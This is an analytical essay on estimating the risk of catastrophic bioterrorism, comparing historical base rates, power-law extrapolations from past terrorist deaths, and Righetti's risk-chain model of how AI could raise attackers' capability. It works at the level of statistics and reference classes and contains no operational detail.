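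Aum's failure supports the explanation that terrorists lack the ability to use biological weapons, since the cult plainly wanted them and could not make them work. The small number of biological incidents seems to support the other explanation, that terrorists lack interest. They carried out more than 13,000 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, or over 300 a year, nearly all with ordinary weapons. But willingness depends partly on difficulty. A group that chooses bombs because they are easier might choose differently if biology became easier too, so its past choice doesn't show a lasting lack of interest.

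Data on other kinds of attack can help separate willingness to attack from ability. *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, a 2022 forum post, compares the number of terrorist attacks per million members of various groups. Righetti uses reference classes from other fields to estimate how often anyone would attempt an attack.

### What a run of quiet years can show

As in the conversion from annual to cumulative risk, an annual probability p gives a (1 − p)^N chance of N quiet years. To find an upper bound, we can ask how high p could be before a run of that length became surprising. The usual standard for "surprising" is a chance of 5%:

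(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If terrorists have been able to use modern biology for about 50 years, the upper bound on the annual probability of an attack is 3/50, or 6%. If the probability were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of an attack by now.

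A bound is not a best guess. For that, people often use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that, before seeing any data, we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After N years without an event, the probability for the next year is then

1/(N + 2)

For 50 years, this gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. That is more than six times the 0.3% that the median expert gave for a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and over ten times Righetti's 0.15% for lone actors before AI passes his thresholds. The estimate is this high because of the rule's starting assumption, not because of anything in the history of terrorism. That assumption implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, and 50 years without a catastrophe are too few to outweigh it.

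A different starting assumption gives a much lower probability. Instead, p could be assumed equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is as likely as the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. After the same 50 years, the probability for the next year would be about 0.2%, a ninth of Laplace's figure.

A few quiet decades are weak evidence for one low annual probability over another, because they are likely under both. The chance of 50 quiet years is about 61% if the annual risk is 1 in 100, and 99.5% if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should favour the lower one by only about 62 to 38 after 50 quiet years. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take roughly 300 quiet years. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 quiet years, far longer than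 recorded history.

The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a comment on a statistical study of terrorism, gives an example of this assumption failing. In 1864, nobody had killed a US president in office, so someone forecasting from history alone would have expected no such killings in the next 40 years, but assassins killed Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley in that time.

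The formulas above would have done better than a forecast of zero, but not well. In 1864, the United States had had presidents for 75 years, so Laplace's rule would have given about a 1.3% chance of a killing each year, or an average of half a killing over the next 40 years. The upper bound would have been 4% a year, but the actual rate was 7.5%. That could have been bad luck, or the country may have changed in a way that no one could have inferred from the earlier decades. Such a change is a greater concern for bioterrorism, because most of those 50 quiet years came before AI systems that know much biology.

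### Extrapolating from the size of past attacks

Smaller attacks provide far more data. Most terrorist attacks kill a few people and a handful kill hundreds, and the decline from one size to the next is fairly regular. Statisticians often describe it with a power law, a curve on which multiplying the number of deaths by ten always divides the frequency by the same amount. For attacks above some minimum size m, the chance that one kills at least x people is

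(m/x)^a

where a is the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail, and the more often very large attacks occur.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to test whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used. The largest remaining attack killed about 500. They then used the remaining data to estimate the probability of an attack as large as the one they had removed.

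A simple version of their calculation starts with attacks that kill at least ten people. For these, a is about 1.4, so an attack ten times deadlier is about 25 times rarer. The chance that an attack in this group kills 2,749 or more people is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks in the group, so we would expect 0.38 attacks on the scale of 9/11 over the period, which means a 32% chance of at least one.

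The full method also allows for uncertainty about the curve. Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random resamples of the data, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results, which gave a 30% probability, with a 90% interval from 20% to 41%. When they let the minimum size vary as well, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18–67%. They also tried two curves that fall faster than a power law. A stretched exponential gave 19% and a log-normal gave 11%. All three curves fitted acceptably, so they could not tell from the data which was right. Their overall estimate was 11–35%, and they concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier.

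One of their checks, which fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, comes closer to bioterrorism. It put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as 9/11 at 2.3% over the 40 years, or about 0.06% a year, with an interval that starts at zero. The curve for these weapons had a heavy tail, but the attacks were so rare at every size that the overall chance stayed low. Righetti's estimate is higher, at 0.15% a year, even though it covers only biological attacks by lone actors that kill more than three times as many people. His estimate therefore relies on more than the historical record, which is necessary if he thinks the past understates the danger.

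The forecasts depend on how many attacks occur as well as how deadly they are. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 19–46% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 from 2012 to 2021 if the number of attacks stayed near its 2007 level. The chance was 4–12% with a fifth as many attacks and 64–94% with five times as many.

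Their estimates stop at attacks the size of 9/11, which was about five and a half times as large as the next largest attack in their data. Extending the same power law, with about 25 attacks a year that kill at least ten people, gives an annual chance of 0.16% for an attack that kills 10,000, 1 in 16,000 for one that kills 100,000, and about 1 in 120 billion for one that kills eight billion. The figure for 10,000 deaths happens to match Righetti's, although it covers all weapons and all kinds of terrorist. The last figure relies on a guess about the curve's shape, because it extends the curve to almost three million times the death toll of the largest attack ever recorded.

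### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended a power law to extinction as one of three ways to estimate the risk from biological weapons. They wanted to know whether preventing extinction was a good use of biosecurity money, and a rough order-of-magnitude estimate was enough to answer that.

| Approach | Inputs | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 Oxford conference | Median answer of 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100 | About 1 in 5,000 |
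| Research on dangerous pathogens | 0.016–0.8% chance of a pandemic each year; 1 in 10,000 of those is an existential catastrophe | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Power law for terrorism | One attack a year; 1 in 70,000 kills over 5 billion; 10% of those lead to extinction | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law for war | One war every two years; 1 in 10,000 kills over 5 billion; 10% of those involve biological weapons; 10% of those lead to extinction | 1 in 2 million |

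Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the opinions in the survey highly subjective. For the research model, they start from Gryphon's estimate that accidents in American laboratories have a 0.002–0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. They double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to include the rest of the world. They admit that the final 1 in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary.

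Only the estimate in the third row draws on the history of terrorism. It comes to about 0.014% over a century, or 1 in 7,000, which is roughly 240 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Thorstad contrasted this estimate, among others, with the personal estimates of effective altruists.

Several inputs to this estimate are poorly supported, and the exponent matters most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 0.5, from an earlier study of chemical and biological terrorism, which makes an attack ten times larger only about three times rarer. Using the 1.4 that fits terrorist attacks in general would make the chance of an attack killing more than five billion people about 500 million times smaller. The lower exponent comes from attacks with more relevant weapons, but there have been few of those to estimate it from. Another weak input is their example of a large attack, Aum's, which caused over 1,000 casualties.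 Nearly all of those people survived, but the extrapolation is about deaths.

The rate of one attack a year is too high for this model. It includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody, but the model's power law describes attacks that kill at least one person. Only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone, so using the rate of fatal attacks would lower the estimate about fortyfold.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless call their models conservative, because historical data leave out technology that makes advanced weapons available to far more people, which they consider the main source of future risk. They also argue that uncertainty is not reassuring, because if an extremely low estimate is wrong, the true risk is probably higher.

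### Grilo's very small numbers

In 2023, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to deaths from terrorist attacks, measured as a share of the world's population, then did the same for deaths in war. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) describes the resulting probabilities of extinction as astronomically low. In both analyses, though, the results varied greatly with the type of distribution.

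The 2024 analysis shows how much they vary. It covers annual deaths in all armed conflicts, not only terrorism, from 1400 to 2000. Grilo first fitted all 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years. He then fitted one type, the Pareto distribution (a power law), to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years.

| Curve | Years fitted | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
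| Median of the 111 types | Worst tenth | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto (a more flexible form) | Worst tenth | 0.035%, or 1 in 2,900 |
| Mean of the 111 types | Worst tenth | 0.59%, or 1 in 170 |
| 95th percentile of the 111 types | Worst tenth | About 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| Pareto | Worst 48% | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| Pareto | Years in which conflict killed over about 0.1% of humanity | About 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |
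| Pareto | 32 worst years | About 1 in 110 billion |

Some of the zeros are exact, because certain curves have a maximum death toll below the whole population. Others are positive but too small for the computer to store. At the other extreme, Grilo rejects the 5% figure because an annual risk of that size would have given humanity almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

He puts most weight on the Pareto fits to the very worst years because extinction lies at the far end of the curve, and he thinks the points nearest that end should count most. The curve gets steeper there, as he expects, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. An ordinary power law has no such limit and assigns some probability to wars that kill eighty billion. This is a sensible reason to distrust high estimates from a single power law. *Can a war cause human extinction?* quotes one such estimate, by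 the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, of a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills at least eight billion combatants.

The final estimate depends on which years are used to fit the curve. Using the worst 32 years instead of the worst 48% of years lowers the estimate by a factor of about 14 million, even with the same data and the same type of curve. Grilo thinks 32 points are a large enough sample, but each point is a year, not a separate event. The deadliest years in his data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the points may describe a single conflict.

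Those years also lead the list only because of a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, estimated the share of deaths that records capture in each century, but warned that his estimate was "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo's version of the correction multiplies the recorded deaths of the 1630s by about twelve. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars. The result of 1 in 110 billion depends on this rough adjustment, so it is less precise than it looks.

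### Whether bombs can tell us about epidemics

All of these extrapolations assume that a future attack would be the same kind of event as past ones, which is doubtful for an epidemic. A bomb kills people within its reach, and killing ten times as many usually takes a bigger bomb, more bombs or a more crowded target. The death toll of an epidemic depends mostly on how the disease spreads and how well people respond, and only a little on the attacker's resources. The sizes of ten thousand bombings and shootings provide almost no evidence about spread or response. Even the anthrax letters, the only deadly attack in Gryphon's list of bioterrorism incidents, used a disease that doesn't normally pass from person to person.

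A curve fitted to past deaths can be badly wrong about kinds of events that the data don't include. For example, a curve fitted to deaths from asteroid impacts over the past 200 years would imply practically no chance of an impact that killed a billion people. The true chance is small, but we know that from craters and telescopes. The death toll over those 200 years would be much the same if large impacts were a thousand times more common.

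Grilo replies to the general form of this objection by noting that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, from bows to nuclear bombs, but the share of humanity killed in conflicts each year did not clearly rise. He believes that people who give high estimates put too little weight on the record of similar past events, and that raising the risk by so many orders of magnitude would require extraordinary evidence.

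That point is fair for war, where better weapons came with better defences and stronger reasons not to fight, but it is weaker for terrorism. The worst year in his conflict data killed about 1% of humanity, so extinction would be about a hundred times deadlier than anything observed. The deadliest terrorist attack killed fewer than one person in two million of today's population. Estimating the risk of extinction from terrorism therefore means extrapolating more than two million times beyond the data, and from weapons that don't spread by themselves to weapons that do.

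If past attacks are the wrong reference class, the low estimates lose most of their support, but the objection doesn't justify the high estimates or provide a better number. *Extinction of the human species* notes more generally that estimates of extinction risk are deeply uncertain because extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened.

### A small chance that the model is wrong

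Even if past attacks were a good guide to future ones, an extremely low probability, such as 1 in a trillion, would still be conditional on the model being right. A person's actual probability also has to include the chance that the model is wrong.

Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model that gives an annual probability of 1 in a trillion, and gives the remaining 1% to a model that says 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is the weighted average:

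0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

The model with 1% of the weight accounts for almost the whole estimate, because its contribution is ten million times larger than the favoured model's. The two contributions would be equal only if that 1% fell to about one in a billion. Nobody can be that sure which curve describes rare disasters, especially when the candidates fit the available data about equally well.

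Grilo's own results show the same effect. Across his 111 distributions, the median annual probability of extinction is zero, but the mean is 0.59% because a minority of the distributions give high values. Neither is a good summary. The median stays at zero however plausible some of those high values may be, and the mean weights all the distributions equally, even those that the historical record practically rules out.

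A defender of the low estimates can therefore reply that the weight on a model should depend on what it predicts. A model that implies humanity should already be extinct, such as the curves that give 5% a year, deserves almost no weight. But survival is only weak evidence against a model that gives 1 in 1,000, since at that rate humanity would have had a 55% chance of surviving the 601 years in Grilo's data. Taking that survival into account lowers the weight on that model from 1% to about 0.55%, and the overall probability from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 180,000. As with smaller attacks, the quiet years do little to rule out moderately low probabilities.

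The mixture doesn't make 1 in 100,000 a good estimate either. That figure is almost entirely the product of two invented numbers, the 1% weight on the less favoured model and that model's probability of 1 in 1,000. Someone who gave the model a weight of 10% would get 1 in 10,000, and someone who replaced its 1 in 1,000 with 1 in a million would get 1 in 100 million. The argument therefore has to be about what the less favoured model assumes about attackers, disease and defences, and how much credence those assumptions deserve. Fitting more curves to the deaths from past attacks cannot settle those questions.

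## Models that multiply the steps of an attack

A risk-chain model splits an attack into stages, estimates each one and multiplies the results. Each assumption about attackers, disease and defences has its own number, so a critic can reject one and keep the rest. Righetti used such a model to reach the figures already quoted, a 0.15% chance each year that a lone actor causes an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people, and about 1% if AI passes certain thresholds. He published his inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation. Doing so shows which inputs matter most and reveals a few problems.

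### Six parameters

The model estimates the expected number of capable attacks a year by multiplying four parameters. The first is the number of people with a certain level of education and enough money to equip a laboratory. The second is the share of them who could make a known virus under good conditions. The third is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles that are absent from a laboratory study, such as setting up without help and avoiding the police. The fourth is the share who would make a serious effort lasting at least a month in a given year. The model's other two parameters are the chance that such an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of people who die if it does.

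Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. In the table, the value after an arrow applies once AI passes his thresholds.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
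| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

AI must meet two thresholds. It must raise by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months. A trial with novices could measure this increase. It must also help STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges scores 7 out of 9. In an earlier test, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

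The evidence is best for the number of people. For biology PhDs, he starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates that American universities award each year. He multiplies this by the number of graduating years still of working age, giving older graduates less weight because their skills may be out of date. He then removes people without enough money and scales up to the whole world. That gives about 100,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates.

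Experts disagree much more about who could do the laboratory work. Some of those he interviewed thought even biology PhDs would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do the work. He combined an earlier assessment, a forecasting survey and error rates from other skilled work such as surgery. For STEM graduates, the survey implied about 1%, and one calculation from error rates gave 0.02%.

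To assess the practical obstacles, he looked at 48 past attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded, and 23 high-value heists, of which 18 succeeded. He treated the heists' success rate as an upper bound, since their planners had more resources and successful heists are more likely to be studied.

The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from three further judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable pathogen exists among those already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Their product is 16%, which he rounds up. He bases the death toll on natural epidemics, and the average toll depends heavily on the worst ones. Most of the sources he compares give an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

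### How many people would try

No one has direct evidence of how many people would try to start an epidemic if they could. Righetti therefore uses other, better-documented kinds of violence or extremism as reference classes. The table converts his main comparisons to the same unit.

| Comparison | Attempts per million people a year | How he treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain biological agents, 1993–2024 | 0.01 | Close to a best guess |
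| Organisations that might have chosen an epidemic weapon, 1970–2024 | 0.002 | A rough check |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in an appendix | Close to a best guess |
| Airline pilots who deliberately crashed their aircraft | 0.3 | At least ten times too high |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 | At least ten times too high |
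| Americans with extreme beliefs who might act on them | 0.0005 | Probably too low |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters, for STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Probably too high |

The first figure comes from a database with 13 attempts to obtain biological agents other than toxins. About half of the people whose education is known had a degree, so he counts 6.5 attempts. Dividing that by 21 million STEM graduates and by 30 years gives one attempt a year per 97 million graduates, or about 0.01 per million. Most of the people who made these attempts may not have wanted to cause an epidemic, but the database probably misses many attempts, and he assumes that the two errors roughly cancel.

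The estimate based on beliefs starts with about 450,000 Americans whose apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views could justify causing an epidemic. He bases that number partly on the size of online communities, a method he admits is highly imperfect. He then applies the rate at which people with other extreme views turn to violence, and guesses that between 10% and 50% of violent attempts would involve a pandemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years in the United States. He thinks this is too low because some attackers have no ideology.

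His final rate for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, is about halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. But the 0.1 appears to be a mistake. In the main text, he gives the rate of assassination plots as 32 per 400 million people a year. In the appendix, he divides 32 plots by some 175 million adults over the whole period since the war, which gives one plot per 400 million people a year. The appendix figure is the one that follows from his data, so the 0.1 should be about 0.0025. Halfway between 0.0025 and 0.01 on the same scale is 0.005, a sixth of the rate in the model.

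The appendix also ends with an overall rate of about one in a billion (0.001 per million), 30 times lower than the 0.03 per million he uses. If all three groups' rates were 30 times lower, the annual risk would be about 0.005% instead of 0.15%. Most disputes about the laboratory work could not change the estimate nearly as much.

Another way to check the rates is to apply them to everyone in each group, including the great majority who lack the ability. This gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide: 2 by people without STEM degrees, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 0.045 by biology PhDs. The 13 recorded attempts over roughly 30 years come to about 0.4 a year, and few of those attackers aimed to cause an epidemic. The rates could still be right if capable people are more likely to try, or if most attempts never become public. Righetti has some reason to suspect that most attempts stay hidden.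 About eight American incidents involving the poison ricin have become public this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people have such intentions every year.

He gives biology PhDs a rate ten times higher than other STEM graduates because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. A higher rate for biology PhDs seems plausible, but the factor of ten is a judgement.

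Willingness to attack might also change if attacks became easier. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* claims that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of limited technology, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, the number of attempts could rise much more than twofold, the increase Righetti allows for people without PhDs.

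### Working out the result

For biology PhDs, the baseline calculation is:

150,000 × 20% × 67% ≈ 20,100 able people

20,100 × 0.3 per million × 20% ≈ 0.12% a year

The same steps give the other rows. Adding the groups' probabilities is accurate enough here because they are so small.

| Group | Able people, baseline | Able people, with AI | Annual risk, baseline | Annual risk, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
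| Biology PhDs | 20,100 | 40,200 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total by hand | 124,100 | 1,132,200 | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Total reported by Righetti | 89,000 | 981,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The totals for risk agree well. Righetti's own figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs. In each run, a computer draws a value for each parameter from its range and multiplies the values together. The resulting 90% credible intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. The top of each interval is roughly 70 to 85 times the bottom, so the close match between the central figures helps check the arithmetic but is little evidence of the true risk.

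The 67% and 26% are evidently the share of people who get through, although his summary tables label them as the share who "would still be caught" or stopped. A more detailed table gives almost the same values as success rates, and he explains that PhDs have the higher value because they would find the obstacles easier to overcome. If the label were right, there would be about 306,000 able people at baseline, over three times the number he reports, and the risk with AI would be 2.7%.

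His value for novices is also inconsistent. He writes that he raised it to 50%, but he uses 26% in his detailed table and 33% in the table in his executive summary. With 50%, the hand calculation gives 0.20% at baseline and 2.0% with AI.

### Why ability rises faster than risk

AI raises the number of able people about ninefold in the hand calculation and elevenfold in Righetti's simulation, but it raises the risk only sevenfold in both, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that seldom try. Biology PhDs fall from 16% of able people at baseline to less than 4% with AI, and their share of the risk falls from about 74% to 21%. The average able person is therefore about a quarter less likely to make an attempt than at baseline, even though Righetti doubles the willingness of everyone without a PhD.

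Changing the inputs one group at a time shows where the sevenfold increase comes from. If AI raised the ability of STEM graduates from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. Adding AI's help to biology PhDs and to people without STEM degrees would raise it to 0.69%. Also doubling the willingness of the two less qualified groups would raise it to 1.1%.

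A successful laboratory trial with STEM graduates would directly support only the first of these steps, a threefold increase. The rest depends on judgements about people who weren't in the trial and about how easier attacks would affect motivation. Those judgements are reasonable, but a company that ran the trial and then quoted a sevenfold increase in risk would be relying on them for more than half of that figure.

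Righetti keeps the share of people who get past practical obstacles the same in the AI scenario, even though better planning is one of the two thresholds. Righetti assumes that people who can do the laboratory work without AI are unusually capable, so they are also good at overcoming the practical obstacles. People who need AI for the laboratory work would be more ordinary and would do worse, but Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would make up the difference.

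In another scenario, AI also helps discover new pathogens. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average number of deaths rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The reported annual risk increases only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths nearly quadruple, from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. This is an example of the higher ceiling described earlier.

### Expected deaths

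Multiplying the hand-calculated risks by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,100 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with AI. Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000, about half as many.

The difference arises because he combines a mean, the 2.5 million, with a median, the 2,000 from his simulation results. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few enormous outcomes pull the mean far above the median. His range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the logarithm of deaths follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution), the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million.

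His figure of 2,000 is too low to be the expected number of deaths, as he calls it, because an expected number is a mean. His simulated results have a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If they are roughly log-normal, their mean is between 8,000 and 9,000. For the AI scenario, the same calculation gives between 60,000 and 80,000 deaths instead of 14,000. These means are rough because they depend on the worst few per cent of the simulations, which depend on where he cuts off the largest epidemics.

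The 0.15% also looks like a median, since it lies near the middle of its interval on a logarithmic scale. But when the true annual risk is uncertain, the probability for next year is the mean of the possible values. Under the same assumption, that mean is between 0.3% and 0.4% at baseline and around 3% with AI, so his headline figures understate the risk that his ranges imply.

### Which inputs matter most

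Righetti tested how the median number of deaths changes with the ability and willingness of STEM graduates. If 10% could do the laboratory work and everything else stayed at baseline, the median would be below 10,000 deaths a year. If only willingness changed, with one graduate per million willing to try, about 33 times the baseline, the median would be below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

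Ten times as many able people who are each 33 times as likely to try would carry out about 330 times as many attacks. The model can't show whether ability and willingness would rise together, but they plausibly could. Someone who expects to spend a year on a project with a 1% chance of success has little reason to start. If AI cut the time to three months and raised the chance to 20%, more people might think it worth trying. Publicity about what AI can do could have a similar effect, even if it were exaggerated.

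Willingness is also the largest source of uncertainty about how often attacks would happen. For biology PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk, Righetti's range for the rate of attempts runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. His ranges for the number of PhDs and their laboratory ability each span a factor of 10, and his range for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic spans a factor of 4. If the errors are independent, the rate of attempts contributes about three-fifths of the uncertainty in the risk from PhDs, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale. Even a perfect test of what AI enables people to do would not reduce that part of the uncertainty, but Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information might be able to.

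### The review by experts and superforecasters

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters without his knowing their views. The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and gave a low and a high value for each parameter. They then saw the overall estimate their values implied and could give a different one if they didn't trust it. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on the review and let them revise their answers after seeing the group's.

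Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% at baseline to 0.6% with AI, compared with his 0.15% and 1.05%. The median 90% interval was 0.01% to 1% at baseline and 0.1% to 3.3% with AI. (The web summary of Righetti's report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, but in the report itself they are the reviewers' figures.)

The experts differed from him most on how many people AI would make capable of an attack. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than a fivefold increase, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. They still expected the risk to triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

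The reviewers disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. On several parameters, some reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap, so at least one interval in each such pair must miss the true value. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and arguments before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards his. He acknowledges this trade-off between informing people and anchoring them. The review is good evidence that informed people find his inputs reasonable, but it is not an independent measurement of the risk.

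The reviewers objected to using the same 20% chance of an epidemic for all three groups. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster thought the chance should vary with training, and one reviewer expected that biology PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm than STEM graduates. If the chance were 10% for the less qualified groups, the hand calculation would give 0.14% at baseline and 0.69% with AI, a fivefold increase instead of a sevenfold one.

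### When the stages depend on each other

As with the five premises behind the personal estimates, each probability has to be conditional on the attacker having got through the earlier stages. People often use the average for the whole population at every stage instead, which makes the product too small.

Suppose one in ten would-be attackers is highly capable and has a 50% chance of passing each of two stages, while the other nine each have a 1% chance per stage. Across all ten, the average chance of passing each stage is 5.9%, and multiplying 5.9% by itself gives a 0.35% chance of passing both. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times higher, because most attackers who reach the second stage are highly capable. Some forecasters call the mistake of multiplying these averages the multiple-stage fallacy, and Righetti warned his reviewers about it.

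He responded by raising the practical success rate for novices above the roughly 20% he thought typical of the general population. He made this adjustment by judgement, without a formal correlation in the model, which may partly explain why the value differs between parts of his report. One reviewer said that the laboratory and practical stages were "too intertwined" to estimate one given the other. Another pointed out that the person who handles the science may be terrible at keeping a secret. If that were typical, success in the laboratory would make practical failure more likely, and the rate should be lowered instead.

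Willingness and ability may also be correlated, either positively or negatively. People who know how to do something think of it more readily and are more confident that it will work. But they tend to have good careers to lose. Four reviewers made arguments of this kind for a lower rate of willingness among people with technical degrees, and two argued for a higher rate.

Dependence between the estimates for different groups also affects the credible intervals. Righetti's range for the chance of an attack by a biology PhD runs from 0.02% to 6% a year, a factor of 300. His range for all three groups together runs from 0.1% to 8%, a factor of only 80. The combined range is narrower because the simulation draws each group's values separately, so a guess that is too high for one group is often offset by one that is too low for another. But an estimator who has misjudged how rare it is to want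 an epidemic has probably misjudged it in the same direction for every group. The errors would then add up, so the combined interval should be wider than the one he gives.

### Attackers who try again or change plans

A simple chain gives each attacker one chance at each stage, but real attackers can try again. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts give a 41% chance that at least one works. If one attacker in ten has the necessary skill and the rest never will, still only 10% of them succeed after five attempts. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, because people can learn from failure but many won't learn enough.

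Righetti includes part of this in his estimate of laboratory ability by asking how long people persist. He concludes that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, based on terrorist plots and the survey, supplemented by data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. The survey's median respondent thought a STEM graduate's chance of success would rise from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. Together, these estimates imply that people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of successes, although they are a small minority of those who start.

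AI could therefore have a large effect on novices only if it helped people who now give up within three to six months. Faster progress might also make novices more persistent, since people tend to continue with something that seems to be working, but the model treats persistence as fixed.

Attackers can also change their plans. In a chain with a single route, any blocked stage ends the attempt. Some attackers would look for another route, so the estimate is too low. Others would switch to an easier weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it turned to nerve gas after its biological efforts failed, and would no longer add to the biological risk. Defenders adapt too, and a model with constant inputs can't represent any of these changes.

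### Groups and more powerful attackers

The most important limit on Righetti's result is that it leaves out organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo.

The exclusion is incomplete, because some of his evidence about lone actors comes from larger organisations. The second row of the comparison table above uses a database of organisations that pursued unconventional weapons. Rose Hadshar, who compiled the database, judged that about 2.5 of them would have wanted an epidemic weapon if the technology had been available. Aum was the only strong case, and the possible ones included al-Qaeda and Islamic State. This record is more directly relevant to groups than to individuals with STEM degrees.

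A version of the model for organised groups would need different values for almost every parameter. The first would be the number of organisations, which is far smaller than the number of STEM graduates. Groups can pool money and skills and replace members who give up, so their technical success rate should be higher than that of novices. But they wouldn't necessarily do better than a skilled individual. In Rose and colleagues (2024), which Righetti cites, experts rated the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 40–50% for somewhat capable groups.

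Groups are also easier to catch. In data he cites on terrorists in general, lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 for groups. Groups may also be less willing to start an epidemic, because a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Both al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. A group that did want an epidemic might make more attempts and cause more deaths in each, so the last two parameters could be higher.

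A rough calculation suggests that groups could add about as much risk as the baseline for lone actors, roughly doubling the total. If 2.5 organisations in 54 years would have tried, the rate is about 0.046 attempts a year. Multiplying that by a 45% chance of technical success, an invented 50% chance of getting past the practical obstacles and the same 20% chance of an epidemic gives about 0.2% a year. But this estimate relies on one strong case, and on the assumption that all the other organisations would have changed their plans if the technology had been available.

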